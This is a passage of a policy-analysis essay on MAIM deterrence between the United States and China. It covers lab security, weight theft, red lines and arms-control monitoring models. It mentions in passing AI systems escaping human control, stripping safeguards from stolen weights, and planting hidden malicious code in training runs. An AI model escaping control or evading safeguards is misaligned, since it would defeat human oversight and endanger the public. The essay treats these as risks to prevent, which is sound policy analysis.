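Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for security that could withstand attacks by states in 2024. He wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases, with researchers working in rooms built for handling classified information. Staff would accept constant monitoring and less freedom to leave their jobs. He said this would be extremely difficult, and *Superintelligence Strategy* later made the same point. A security expert had told him that even after a crash programme by private companies, China could probably still steal the model weights if it made them its top priority. Aschenbrenner concluded that the government would have to help, and soon, because the work would take years.

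He also answered the objection about competitiveness. A lab that slows its research by 10 per cent to improve security may lose ground to other American labs, so no lab wants to go first. He argued that the country as a whole would do better to move at 90 per cent of full speed and keep its discoveries than to move at full speed and lose them all. This argument is persuasive to the extent that China's progress comes from theft. If China mostly makes its own discoveries or learns from published work, the slowdown gains the United States very little.

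Public evidence on that point is thin. In 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But his prediction was mainly about research ideas, which can leak without leaving a trace, and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

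Arnold updated the argument in August 2025 in the defence publication War on the Rocks. He proposed regulating AI models in tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while developers of intermediate ones would disclose their safety tests and keep model weights and new methods secret. The most dangerous models would need government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treated the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He argued that the United States already takes such precautions with nuclear facilities.

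Eight days later Arnold published the AI Frontiers commentary on MAIM's observability problem, in which he urged states to look beyond chips and data centres to new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data. His security proposal would classify most of these methods. If the American government followed both articles, it would hide from China the information that, according to the second, China needs to judge American progress correctly.

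The two positions are easier to reconcile if Arnold wants to correct an imbalance. He thinks Chinese intelligence has an easier task than American intelligence, so he could consistently want the United States to see more of China's projects and China to see less of America's. That would serve American interests, but it would not provide the mutual visibility MAIM needs. The other way to reconcile them is for the two governments to agree to tell each other certain things while blocking espionage. Arnold supports mandatory disclosure for some models, but the audits he proposes for the most dangerous ones would inform only the American government.

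The Security Level 5 Task Force, the Institute for Security and Technology project that produced the draft standard, gives another reason for strong security that has little to do with China. According to *Lisa Thiergart*, the Foresight Institute's profile of the task force's senior director, the group wants to keep unsafe models from spreading and contain AI systems that escape human control, which would allow more time for safety research. A network secured against spies can also help contain an AI system. Thiergart and colleagues say that the defences for the two problems overlap substantially, although their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

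This complicates the case against SL5. State-proof security could make the United States less likely to lose control of its AI, but China could not confirm from outside that the risk had fallen, and it would grow more afraid of American domination.

The task force wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It does not ask them to adopt SL5 now. The Institute for Progress essay also recommends developing the tools without necessarily deploying them all at once. This might look like a compromise with MAIM, since labs would stay fairly open until the danger became acute.

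The timing would be bad for deterrence, however. Thiergart and colleagues list a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for SL5. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter that step, so the lab would close itself off just when its rivals most needed to look inside. Rivals who noticed the preparations would know that something important was coming and that they had perhaps six months left to act. That warning could lead them to negotiate, or to attack before the time ran out.

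Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, describe an openly confrontational alternative to MAIM. The United States could harden its projects, hide their progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a version of MAIM that lacks well-coordinated red lines and escalation ladders. The plan depends on China believing the threat of retaliation even when it might also believe that waiting means permanent defeat.

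### Theft as a source of parity

Delaney argues that stealing model weights can calm a country that is behind, though most advocates of security treat such theft simply as a loss. He and Wildeford judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader of their essay commented that stealing weights is arguably a form of maiming, because it narrows the gap between two countries as sabotage does. Theft is also far less violent than sabotage, since the victim loses its lead but keeps its model and data centre.

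Theft can have this calming effect only if the thief has enough chips to run the stolen model, expects to be able to steal the next one too, and gets a copy that stays useful. If an intelligence recursion can make a lead of months overwhelming, a stolen model could be badly out of date within weeks once the recursion was under way. Occasional theft would then preserve parity while progress was gradual, but not when the gap became most frightening.

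Aschenbrenner worried most that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research, because it could then start its own cycle of AI improving AI even if it had been far behind. He argued that an American lead of one or two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would not. On his account, a theft that eased China's fear of being dominated would also make it more likely that somebody lost control of the technology. Researchers have used race models to examine the link between leads and caution more formally.

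Stolen models may also spread further. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains a model's weights could remove its safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely. Even if a foreign government kept its stolen copy secret, criminals would have another place to steal the model from. Terrorists who couldn't break into the American lab could target the foreign agency instead if its security were weaker. This is a serious problem for the middle setting. *Superintelligence Strategy* doesn't invite China to take American weights, but a lab that cannot stop China from taking them has to trust China to guard them. China has a reason to guard them, because terrorists with a dangerous model would threaten it as well.

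A secret theft could also leave the United States thinking it was still comfortably ahead when China knew it had caught up. That belief could make American labs more cautious, because they would feel less hurried, but it could also lead Washington to take a tough line in a crisis, relying on a lead that no longer existed.

Strong protection of weights might eventually also help a country reassure its rivals about how it uses its models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) observes that monitoring how a country uses a model requires monitoring every running copy. One promising approach is to confine the weights to a few known sites, with security so strong that the other side can verify that even insiders could not leak them. A cap on copying would serve that purpose as well as preventing theft. But to prove that its defences worked, a lab would have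 to show its rival details that could help a thief get past them.

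## Objections from deterrence theory

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a form of deterrence, and several critics have asked whether it meets the usual requirements. David Abecassis gives the most systematic answer in *Refining MAIM*, which MIRI published in April 2025 as his own view and not the institute's. Drawing partly on the work of Michael Mazarr, a deterrence scholar at RAND, he lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

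1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the deterring state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
7. The rival takes costs and benefits into account.

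Concealment makes the red line harder to monitor. Protection against sabotage makes the threat less believable and reduces the losses a developer expects. Protection against theft raises the possible gain from winning the race. The remaining conditions depend mainly on where governments draw the line, what they say about it and how their leaders think.

### A red line that rivals can monitor

Abecassis thinks an intelligence recursion is a poor red line because it comes too late. A lab may legitimately have AI systems writing software on their own, and it could switch them to AI research with little outward change. A rival would have to notice and respond before the project produced, say, a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Labs also hand research over to AI gradually, so a state could practise "salami slicing", in which no single step seems to justify an attack. Rendall,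 Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the early stages are arguably already visible in the use of coding agents for AI engineering. If so, the process began without any obvious moment for a rival to object.

Governments could instead draw the line at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, but Abecassis sees problems there too. A model trained to write better code will probably also be better at AI research, so the line would cover a lot of ordinary development. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve a finished model considerably with further training and supporting software. A foreign government would have to judge a model's capabilities from outside, when even the lab building it is unsure of them. AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on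 Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which is deterred even though it does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down.

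These examples show that a state can leave its red line vague, but not that it can do without monitoring. Everyone notices when the power grid goes down, and NATO can track a jet on radar, so both sides at least know what happened. A rival might be unsure whether a recursion inside a closed lab had happened.

### Arnold's four problems

Arnold, in a commentary for AI Frontiers, gives four reasons why monitoring would fail. One is that states would watch chips, computing power and data centres because these are the easiest to count, but progress also comes from new research ideas, as DeepSeek's unexpected success showed. Hendrycks and Khoja do not answer this directly, but point to proposals for tracking chips' locations and for AI-assisted inspections of data centres, which would mainly help with monitoring hardware.

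Speed is another problem. Arnold fears that a lab could make a breakthrough and use it before a rival clearly understood what was happening. Each side might then expect the other to attack if it suspected a breakthrough, and decide to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would be slow enough to interrupt. But a rival can act only once it detects the recursion. If the recursion takes a year and stays hidden for ten months, the rival has two months to interrupt it.

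Arnold also expects AI development to be too dispersed to monitor. He counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied European countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes AI-assisted verification for when development is less centralised, but Arnold objects that these tools may arrive too late. Hendrycks and Khoja's point about exposed data centres still holds, because computing power is less dispersed than research. A saboteur may need to reach only a few buildings, even if a spy would have to cover every lab to find the decisive idea.

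Finally, spying can cause escalation. The superpowers tacitly tolerated some espionage during the Cold War, but Arnold notes that botched missions nearly caused dangerous crises. Spying can also turn into theft, and a state that fears sabotage has good reason to spread false information that understates its progress. Hendrycks and Khoja say that intelligence agencies would spy on rival AI projects anyway. That is probably right, but under MAIM a government that finds a foreign spy in a data centre has more reason to suspect that sabotage will follow.

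The general answer to Arnold from proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that poor visibility into rival projects and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM can deter anyone when visibility is poor.

### How hardening could change a decision to strike

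An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of intelligence matters. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival has begun an intelligence recursion. Spies raise the alarm 80 per cent of the time if it has, and 10 per cent of the time if it has not. After the rival hardens its labs, they detect only 40 per cent of real recursions. The table shows the expected results across 1,000 such situations, 50 of which involve a real recursion.

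| | Before hardening | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Real recursions that spies catch | 40 | 20 |
| False alarms | 95 | 95 |
| Chance of a recursion after an alarm | 30% | 17% |
| Real recursions that spies miss | 10 | 30 |
| Chance of a recursion after silence | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Hardening a lab's security makes both an alarm and the absence of one weaker evidence of whether a rival has started a recursion. Even before hardening, most alarms are false, because recursions are rare and harmless projects are common.

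Both changes matter because a state can deter a recursion only if it is more likely to strike when one is under way than when none is. Suppose a cautious government would strike if it thought the chance of a recursion was above 20 per cent. Before hardening, it strikes after an alarm and otherwise waits. After hardening, it puts the chance at only 17 per cent even after an alarm, so it never strikes, and the rival can start a recursion without fear of a strike.

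A more frightened government might strike whenever its suspicion exceeds 2 per cent. Before the rival hardens its labs, that suspicion falls to 1.2 per cent if spies report nothing, so the government holds back. After the hardening, suspicion is still 3.4 per cent when spies report nothing, so the government strikes whatever they report, and the rival gains nothing by showing restraint.

Governments with thresholds between 3.4 and 17 per cent would still act on their spies' reports, but the deterrent would be weaker. A developer that began a recursion would face a 40 per cent chance of attack instead of 80 per cent, while one that held back would still face a 10 per cent chance.

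The example assumes that the rival infers nothing from hardening, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja would treat it as a sign of hostile intentions if the state also refused to negotiate. If hardening alone doubled the rival's initial suspicion to 10 per cent, an alarm would again put it at about 31 per cent, and silence would lower it to 7 per cent. The detection rate would stay at 80 per cent if a lab protected its weights without reducing what spies could learn about its progress.

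Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, worried most about what a frightened government might do. In an early critique of MAIM, which Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, they warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studied the other's projects with near-paranoid intensity. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the fear would exist anyway, and that agreed escalation ladders and inspections would make it less dangerous. Escalation ladders could make a mistaken attack less severe, but reducing the chance of one would require better information.

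### The circularity charge

*Superintelligence Strategy* expects threats of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

He says one possible solution is for a state to threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival becomes more transparent. He says this seems unprecedented and notes that states have reason to resist such blackmail. The state making the threats would also have to examine any resulting disclosure with great care.

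Hendrycks and Khoja respond to this objection only indirectly, by proposing that states begin with unilateral spying and sabotage and add verification later. On their account, a state needs only enough intelligence to make an attack plausible, not full transparency, before it makes its first threat. It can then use any access it wins to make later threats more precise.

This breaks the circle as long as spies can see something at the start. A lab that shuts out spies before any inspectors arrive removes that first step, so Abecassis's objection becomes stronger as labs tighten security. Some threats would still be possible. A comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, in defence of MAIM, suggests that a state could threaten any project that tries to build a large underground data centre. That threat would require evidence of construction, which satellites might supply, but it would not help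 against a lab that only secured its network.

### Red lines on chips and computing power

Abecassis would draw the red lines much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating enough computing power in data centres to train a frontier model. States could monitor these activities more easily than research inside a lab, and would have more time to respond. His essay opens with a similar idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call in TIME for an international moratorium whose signatories would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

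Most lab security would be compatible with such a regime. A lab could keep its weights and research ideas secret, and only hidden hardware would be a serious problem. American analysts would also no longer have to guess what a Chinese stockpile of chips was for, as in Arnold's example of a false alarm, because a large enough stockpile would itself be the violation. That would simplify enforcement but also rule out some harmless projects.

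Abecassis wants to forestall advanced AI development altogether, and accepts that this would delay some of its benefits. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), most development could continue and states would give up only the most dangerous steps, which should be easier to negotiate. Better algorithms would also weaken limits on hardware, because developers could do more with the same chips, so states would have to keep lowering the limits.

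Hendrycks and Khoja would also draw earlier red lines if a recursion moved too fast, but they would improve visibility first. Abecassis would start with what states can already see, which is safer if labs are likely to tighten their security before governments agree on inspections.

### Whether sabotage could stop a project

Even a state that could see everything a rival's AI project was doing might be unable to stop it. Abecassis points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. An attack on hardware would have to reach many machines of different kinds, run by different organisations, before someone turned off the power. He cites the limited damage the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iran's centrifuges, and says that sabotage in the tabletop exercises he has seen slowed AI development without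 halting it. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere. According to Mazarr's critique for RAND, neither rival could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI development much more fragile than these critics do, but they and the critics also seem to have different goals in mind. Disabling one training project might require attacks on only a few sites, while keeping a determined country from ever finishing could require attacks on hundreds. MAIM can work by disabling one project if the delay is long enough for the attacking country to catch up or for the two countries to negotiate.

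Delaney suggests that China could sabotage an American training run less directly, by planting hidden malicious code in it or just claiming to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own model for military purposes. Good security would weaken this threat even if China had planted nothing, because a lab that could show its training run was clean would have less reason to believe the claim.

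### Whether the cost is high enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a state which gives up its AI programme loses roughly as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a state threatened with sabotage might as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Abecassis similarly argues that the prospect of a delay will not stop leaders who believe that the winner of the AI race will dominate the world and the loser will be at its mercy.

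As hardening makes sabotage less reliable, deterrence has to rely more on punishment, which carries a greater risk of escalation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state is sure that its rival will attack, and that the state gets nothing if it gives up or the attack succeeds. If attacks succeed 90 per cent of the time, the state still has a 10 per cent chance of winning, so the rival must threaten additional harm worth more than a tenth of the prize to deter it. If hardening cuts the success rate to 50 per cent, that harm must be worth more than half the prize.

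Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow and steer a state that continued, but this is a weaker claim than that states will be deterred. Their better answer is that states would probably prefer mutual visibility and leverage to an all-out race. If both countries slowed down together, a state that stopped would keep its security and lose only its chance of dominance. Delaney likewise expects that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably accept limits on its own. Abecassis also allows that a high risk of losing a huge investment might deter cautious leaders, even if the gamble looked worthwhile on paper.

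### Whether a rival would dare

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would risk attacking a nuclear power's data centres. They note that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can work. But if the threat works as well as they say, it may also discourage China from sabotaging American AI projects. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay calls such threats of retaliation "effective hardening", since they can protect a data centre without changes to the building.

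Wildeford and Delaney also note that people regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over something that looks harmless, but think a state might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Concealment would make evidence of this harder to get, so it could make a government less willing to attack as well as less able to locate its targets.

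Closing off cyberattacks would leave China in a particularly difficult position. Delaney notes that it apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States could be sure were not nuclear-armed. A conventional strike on an American data centre might therefore look like the start of a nuclear war. That risk could make Chinese leaders back down, but if they did not, the result could be catastrophic.

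### Resilience instead of vulnerability

Mazarr draws the opposite conclusion from Hendrycks and his co-authors about hardening. He argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to hide, disperse and defend its own. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, his RAND colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

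Mazarr's plan relies on superintelligence arriving gradually and unevenly, so that no single breakthrough lets one country dominate the other. If he is right, a state can safely let its rival's projects become harder to attack. He admits that leaders might act rashly if they believed otherwise, even mistakenly, so his plan also calls for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI. But if China followed the same advice and hid its own projects, American intelligence agencies would find it harder to reassure their leaders.

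## A formal model of when monitoring makes a deal possible

Inspections could reassure a rival that cannot learn enough by spying, but they also bring the rival's people inside. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use game theory to model this problem, which they call the transparency-security trade-off. They ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms when an agreement could leave each as secure as an arms race would and save money. Fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side look anywhere. They argue that a state which does so may also show its rival how to attack it.

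The model concerns weapons, but it carries over to AI if "arming" means starting an intelligence recursion or crossing some other red line.

### The players and their choices

States A and B disagree over how to divide something, such as territory or influence. B can arm, and A can monitor B. In each round, A either offers B a share or takes a costly action that ends the game. The action might be an invasion, a limited strike, sanctions or an arms build-up by A. Coe and Vaynman treat these as equivalent because each is costly to A and protects its power relative to B's. Sabotaging a data centre would also fit this description.

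If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection leads to conflict. If B accepts, it can still try to arm in secret. Everyone notices if the attempt succeeds. If it fails, A may detect it before the next round.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Weight that a state puts on the next round compared with this one (below 1). The whole dispute is worth $1/(1-\delta)$ to the two states together |
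| $k$ | Cost to B of one attempt to arm |
| $\lambda$ | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
| $\tau_c$, $\tau_o$ | Chance that A detects a failed attempt when B is closed or open to monitoring |
| $W_c$, $W_o$, $W_n$ | What a state gets from conflict when B is closed, open or newly armed. A superscript shows which state |
| $V_c$ | What a state can expect if there is no deal |
| $V_p$ | What a state can expect after A catches B cheating |
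| $S$ | Surplus from a deal: the value of the dispute minus both states' $V_p$ |

Opening up can help A in a conflict and hurt B, so $W_o^A \ge W_c^A$ and $W_o^B \le W_c^B$. B does best in a conflict if it is newly armed.

Without a deal, B arms and stays closed. In the online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that B stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, and A would respond by offering less or attacking. B is not trying to hide its arming, which A expects anyway. Secrecy is therefore weaker evidence of hostile plans than Hendrycks and Khoja suggest. Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes.

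### The two requirements

In a deal, A gives B a better share in return for not arming. A closed deal relies on A's own intelligence, and B admits nobody. Coe and Vaynman show that such a deal is possible if and only if

$$\delta[\lambda+\tau_c(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k+\delta\lambda[W_n^B-V_p^B].$$

The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the chance of success times the advantage of being armed over being caught, minus the cost of trying. The left side is the largest reward A can withdraw, multiplied by the chance that B loses it. B loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows about it, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

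As an invented example that ignores the small discount between rounds, suppose an attempt costs B 1 and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, and being armed is worth 83 more to B than being caught. The temptation is then 0.1 × 83 − 1 = 7.3. If the surplus is 10, A must detect at least 70 per cent of failed attempts, because 10 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7) is also 7.3. If being armed were worth 100 more than being caught, instead of 83, A would need to detect 89 per cent.

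A deal on superintelligence would therefore need very good monitoring, since a state might gain enormously by cheating. An earlier red line, such as Abecassis's limit on computing power, should need less, because a state that crossed it would still be some way from superintelligence. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less.

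If A's own intelligence is too weak, the states need an open deal, in which B admits inspectors or provides information. The first condition still applies, with $\tau_o$ in place of $\tau_c$ and with punishment values that allow for A attacking while B is open. There is also a second condition:

$$1+\delta W_o^A-k+\delta[\lambda W_n^B+(1-\lambda)V_c^B] \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\delta}.$$

Here $W_o^A$ is what A could get by using what it has learned from inspections to attack. The terms from $-k$ onwards are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and arming. The 1 is the value of the current round, which the states share before either can profit from breaking the deal. If the total exceeds the value of the dispute, no division can satisfy both states, and one of them will break the deal.

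Suppose, in the same example, that A would attack without a deal. Expelling the inspectors and arming is worth 7.3 more to B than that conflict, which leaves 2.7 of the surplus of 10 for A. If what the inspectors learn would improve A's result in a conflict by more than 2.7, A could not credibly promise to leave B alone, and B would refuse to admit the inspectors.

These conditions are the transparency requirement, which sets a minimum level of detection, $\underline{\tau}$, and the security requirement, which sets a maximum safe level of openness, $\overline{\tau_o}$. When spying alone is not enough, a deal is possible only if $\underline{\tau}\le\overline{\tau_o}$.

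If monitoring revealed nothing of military use, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. Detection would not have to be perfect. But they assume rounds short enough that an attempt is unlikely to succeed before A looks again, and a fast recursion might break that assumption. In the example, with a 10 per cent chance of success per round, even perfect detection would fail if being armed were worth more than 110 extra to B.

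In the basic model only B can arm, whereas the United States and China would each be developing AI and watching the other. Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and watch each other, and get similar results. A closed deal requires good enough intelligence about both states, and an open deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either of them.

### How the authors tested it

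The theory predicts a closed deal where spying is good enough, an open deal where spying falls short but inspections are safe, and no deal otherwise. Coe and Vaynman compared these predictions with the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, arms talks between the world wars, and several Cold War negotiations. They looked for evidence of how well officials thought they could spy on the other side and what those officials feared inspectors would learn.

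The interwar talks are a useful test because the same governments negotiated over several kinds of weapon. They agreed to limit large warships in the Washington and London naval treaties, which had no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections were "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because conscription could expand an army quickly and a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers.

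France wanted inspections for any limits on air and land forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how far its stocks of war material had run down, and the French might then have doubted its promise to defend them against Germany. The United States worried that the Japanese would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines. The governments reached no agreement on these forces.

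These records are good evidence that officials understood the trade-off and acted on it. They are weaker evidence that it was the main obstacle, because Coe and Vaynman chose the cases and political hostility could also have prevented agreement. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe partly dispute the explanation for one Cold War success. They argue that an agreement on long-range missiles became easier in the 1970s not only because satellites had improved, but also because Soviet missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets.

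### Hardening in a worked example

Suppose the United States and China are considering a ban on intelligence recursions. The watching state needs at least a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation. The watched state will accept at most a 10 per cent increase in its vulnerability, meaning the chance that the watching state could use what it learns to disable or overtake the watched state's projects. Both numbers are invented.

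| Method | Detection | Added vulnerability | Enough for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 40% | 5% | No, they miss too much |
| Free-roaming inspectors | 90% | 30% | No, they learn too much |
| Inspectors behind an information barrier | 80% | 8% | Yes |

An information barrier lets inspectors confirm an agreed fact without seeing the data behind it. Simply restricting the free-roaming inspectors might not work. If restrictions reduced detection and the watched state's added vulnerability in proportion, inspectors who still detected 70 per cent of violations would add 23 per cent to that vulnerability. Restrictions tight enough to lower the added vulnerability to 10 per cent would also lower detection to 30 per cent.

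Now suppose that hackers, informants and satellites initially detect 75 per cent of violations. The states need 70 per cent for a closed deal, so they can make one without inspectors. The labs then harden their security, and detection falls to 45 per cent. The states now have to negotiate inspections to make up the shortfall. They can still make a deal if inspectors behind an information barrier are available. If the only alternative is free-roaming inspectors, hardening has made a deal impossible.

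Hardening can also make inspections less effective. In the model, inspections supplement a state's own intelligence, and inspectors may learn from an informant which building to visit. If losing such tips cut detection behind the barrier from 80 to 65 per cent, even the best method in the table would no longer be enough.

Claim C, that hardening pushes rivals towards negotiated transparency, is therefore only partly supported. Hardening increases the need for agreed monitoring but does not by itself make that monitoring safe, because a lab that can keep hackers out may still have no way to stop an invited inspector from remembering what they saw on a whiteboard.

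Coe and Vaynman don't discuss this, but their model suggests that different kinds of hardening should have different effects. Concealment lowers $\tau_c$, the chance of detection without cooperation. A cap on copying data out of a secure site leaves that chance largely unchanged but stops an inspector from taking the weights. Protection against sabotage could lower $W_o^A$, since A gains less from knowing a data centre's layout if it can't damage the building. That would make it safer for B to admit inspectors, but B would also have less to fear if A caught it cheating.

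Hardening labs can rule out a closed deal only if one was possible before. If Arnold is right about how hard Chinese labs are to infiltrate, the United States would probably need inspections in China for any deal, and hardening American labs would mean that China also needed inspections in the United States.

### When better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that a better monitoring tool can make agreement harder. She asks how a technology affects what states can see on their own, whether they can prove that they collect only what they agreed to, and what the watched state can hide.

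Better unilateral monitoring generally helps make a deal possible. Small, cheap satellites can watch a site more often, and they add no new danger under an agreement because they would be overhead anyway. A tool that works inside a facility is riskier, so the watched state has to know what it records, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A fixed camera is easier to trust than an inspector because both sides can agree on where it points and how sharp its pictures are. Nobody can check what an inspector remembers, even if he hands over all his notes when he leaves.

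AI is a poor monitoring tool by this standard. It could search satellite images faster than human analysts, but a state that used it for inspections would struggle to prove what it had extracted without revealing secret algorithms. The watched state would also no longer know which details were safe to show, because AI could combine harmless-looking ones with other intelligence. Vaynman concludes that, on balance, using AI for monitoring would make agreements less likely.

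Vaynman's examples of AI being fooled by altered images predate today's models, but the problem of trust does not depend on the AI's accuracy. It is a serious difficulty for the suggestion in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI systems could carry out inspections. Vaynman suggests that rival states develop an AI inspection tool together from the beginning, so that both know its limits.

Her point about hiding applies to lab security. A state's rival needs more intrusive monitoring if the state can better hide violations, but inspections become safer if the state can better hide secrets unrelated to the agreement. Most ways of hiding things probably hide both, especially in a lab where the evidence of a recursion would be in the research itself.

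### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe use two dimensions to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how developers build it, where they deploy it and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. When distinguishability is low, a rival needs more monitoring. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is high, inspectors are likely to learn about much more than the technology itself.

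The study covers 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. Military nuclear technology is hard to distinguish from civilian, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, but nuclear technology has few uses, so states have accepted intrusive inspections. Warships are easy to distinguish from civilian ships but are widely used, so states have relied on their own intelligence to monitor limits on them.

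The worst combination is a technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used, which the paper calls the "dead zone". Five cases fall in it, including cyber weapons and recent drones. The only agreement covering any of them, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification measures. Five cases is a small sample, though, and other obstacles also affect whether states agree.

Vaynman and Volpe excluded technologies that mainly improve other weapons, so AI is not in their data, but in their conclusion they put military AI in the dead zone because the signs of military use would be hidden in code and AI will be part of so many other systems. An agreement on superintelligence might limit something other than military AI. The other placements in the table are inferences, and they broaden the first dimension from distinguishing between military and civilian use to distinguishing between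 forbidden and permitted activity.

| What an agreement would limit | Distinguishability | Integration | Likely result | Who places it there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military uses of AI | Low | High | Dead zone | Vaynman and Volpe |
| Total computing power in large data centres | Fairly high, if size alone is the violation | High | Remote monitoring or restricted inspections | Inference |
| Training of frontier models | Low from outside | Lower, because it is expensive and needs few sites | Intrusive inspections, as with nuclear technology | Inference |
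| Intelligence recursion | Very low | Uncertain: few labs, but the evidence sits beside their most valuable secrets | Close to the dead zone | Inference |

The placement of frontier training is the least certain. If the data centre used for training also serves banks, hospitals and the armed forces, inspectors could learn about all of them, and training would move towards the dead zone. Using a separate data centre for training would reduce that risk. Government control might increase it, because Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more dangerous at sites that also hold military secrets.

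For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting how states use them rather than whether states have them. Others can observe the effects of an action without looking inside anyone's facilities. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for superintelligence, so MAIM relies on pre-emption.

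## Race models and simulated crises

In Coe and Vaynman's model, good monitoring helps as long as it doesn't show the watching state how to attack. MAIM also requires each country to know roughly how far the other has got. But in some models of technology races, a state sometimes takes more risks after learning where its rival stands, so two countries can be safer if neither knows who is ahead.

These models deal with accidents caused by haste. A lab afraid of losing might skip safety tests on a system that could escape human control. Mazarr worries about another danger, preventive war, which great powers have sometimes started because they feared being subjugated. The race models leave out war and sabotage, so they can't be used to judge whether MAIM would work, but they show how visibility affects the temptation to cut corners.

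### A race in which safety costs speed

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to be first with a powerful and dangerous technology. Each state has a capability $x$, which reflects things like its wealth and military spending. It chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is $k = x - s$. State 1 wins with probability

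$$P_1=\frac{e^{mk_1}}{e^{mk_1}+e^{mk_2}}.$$

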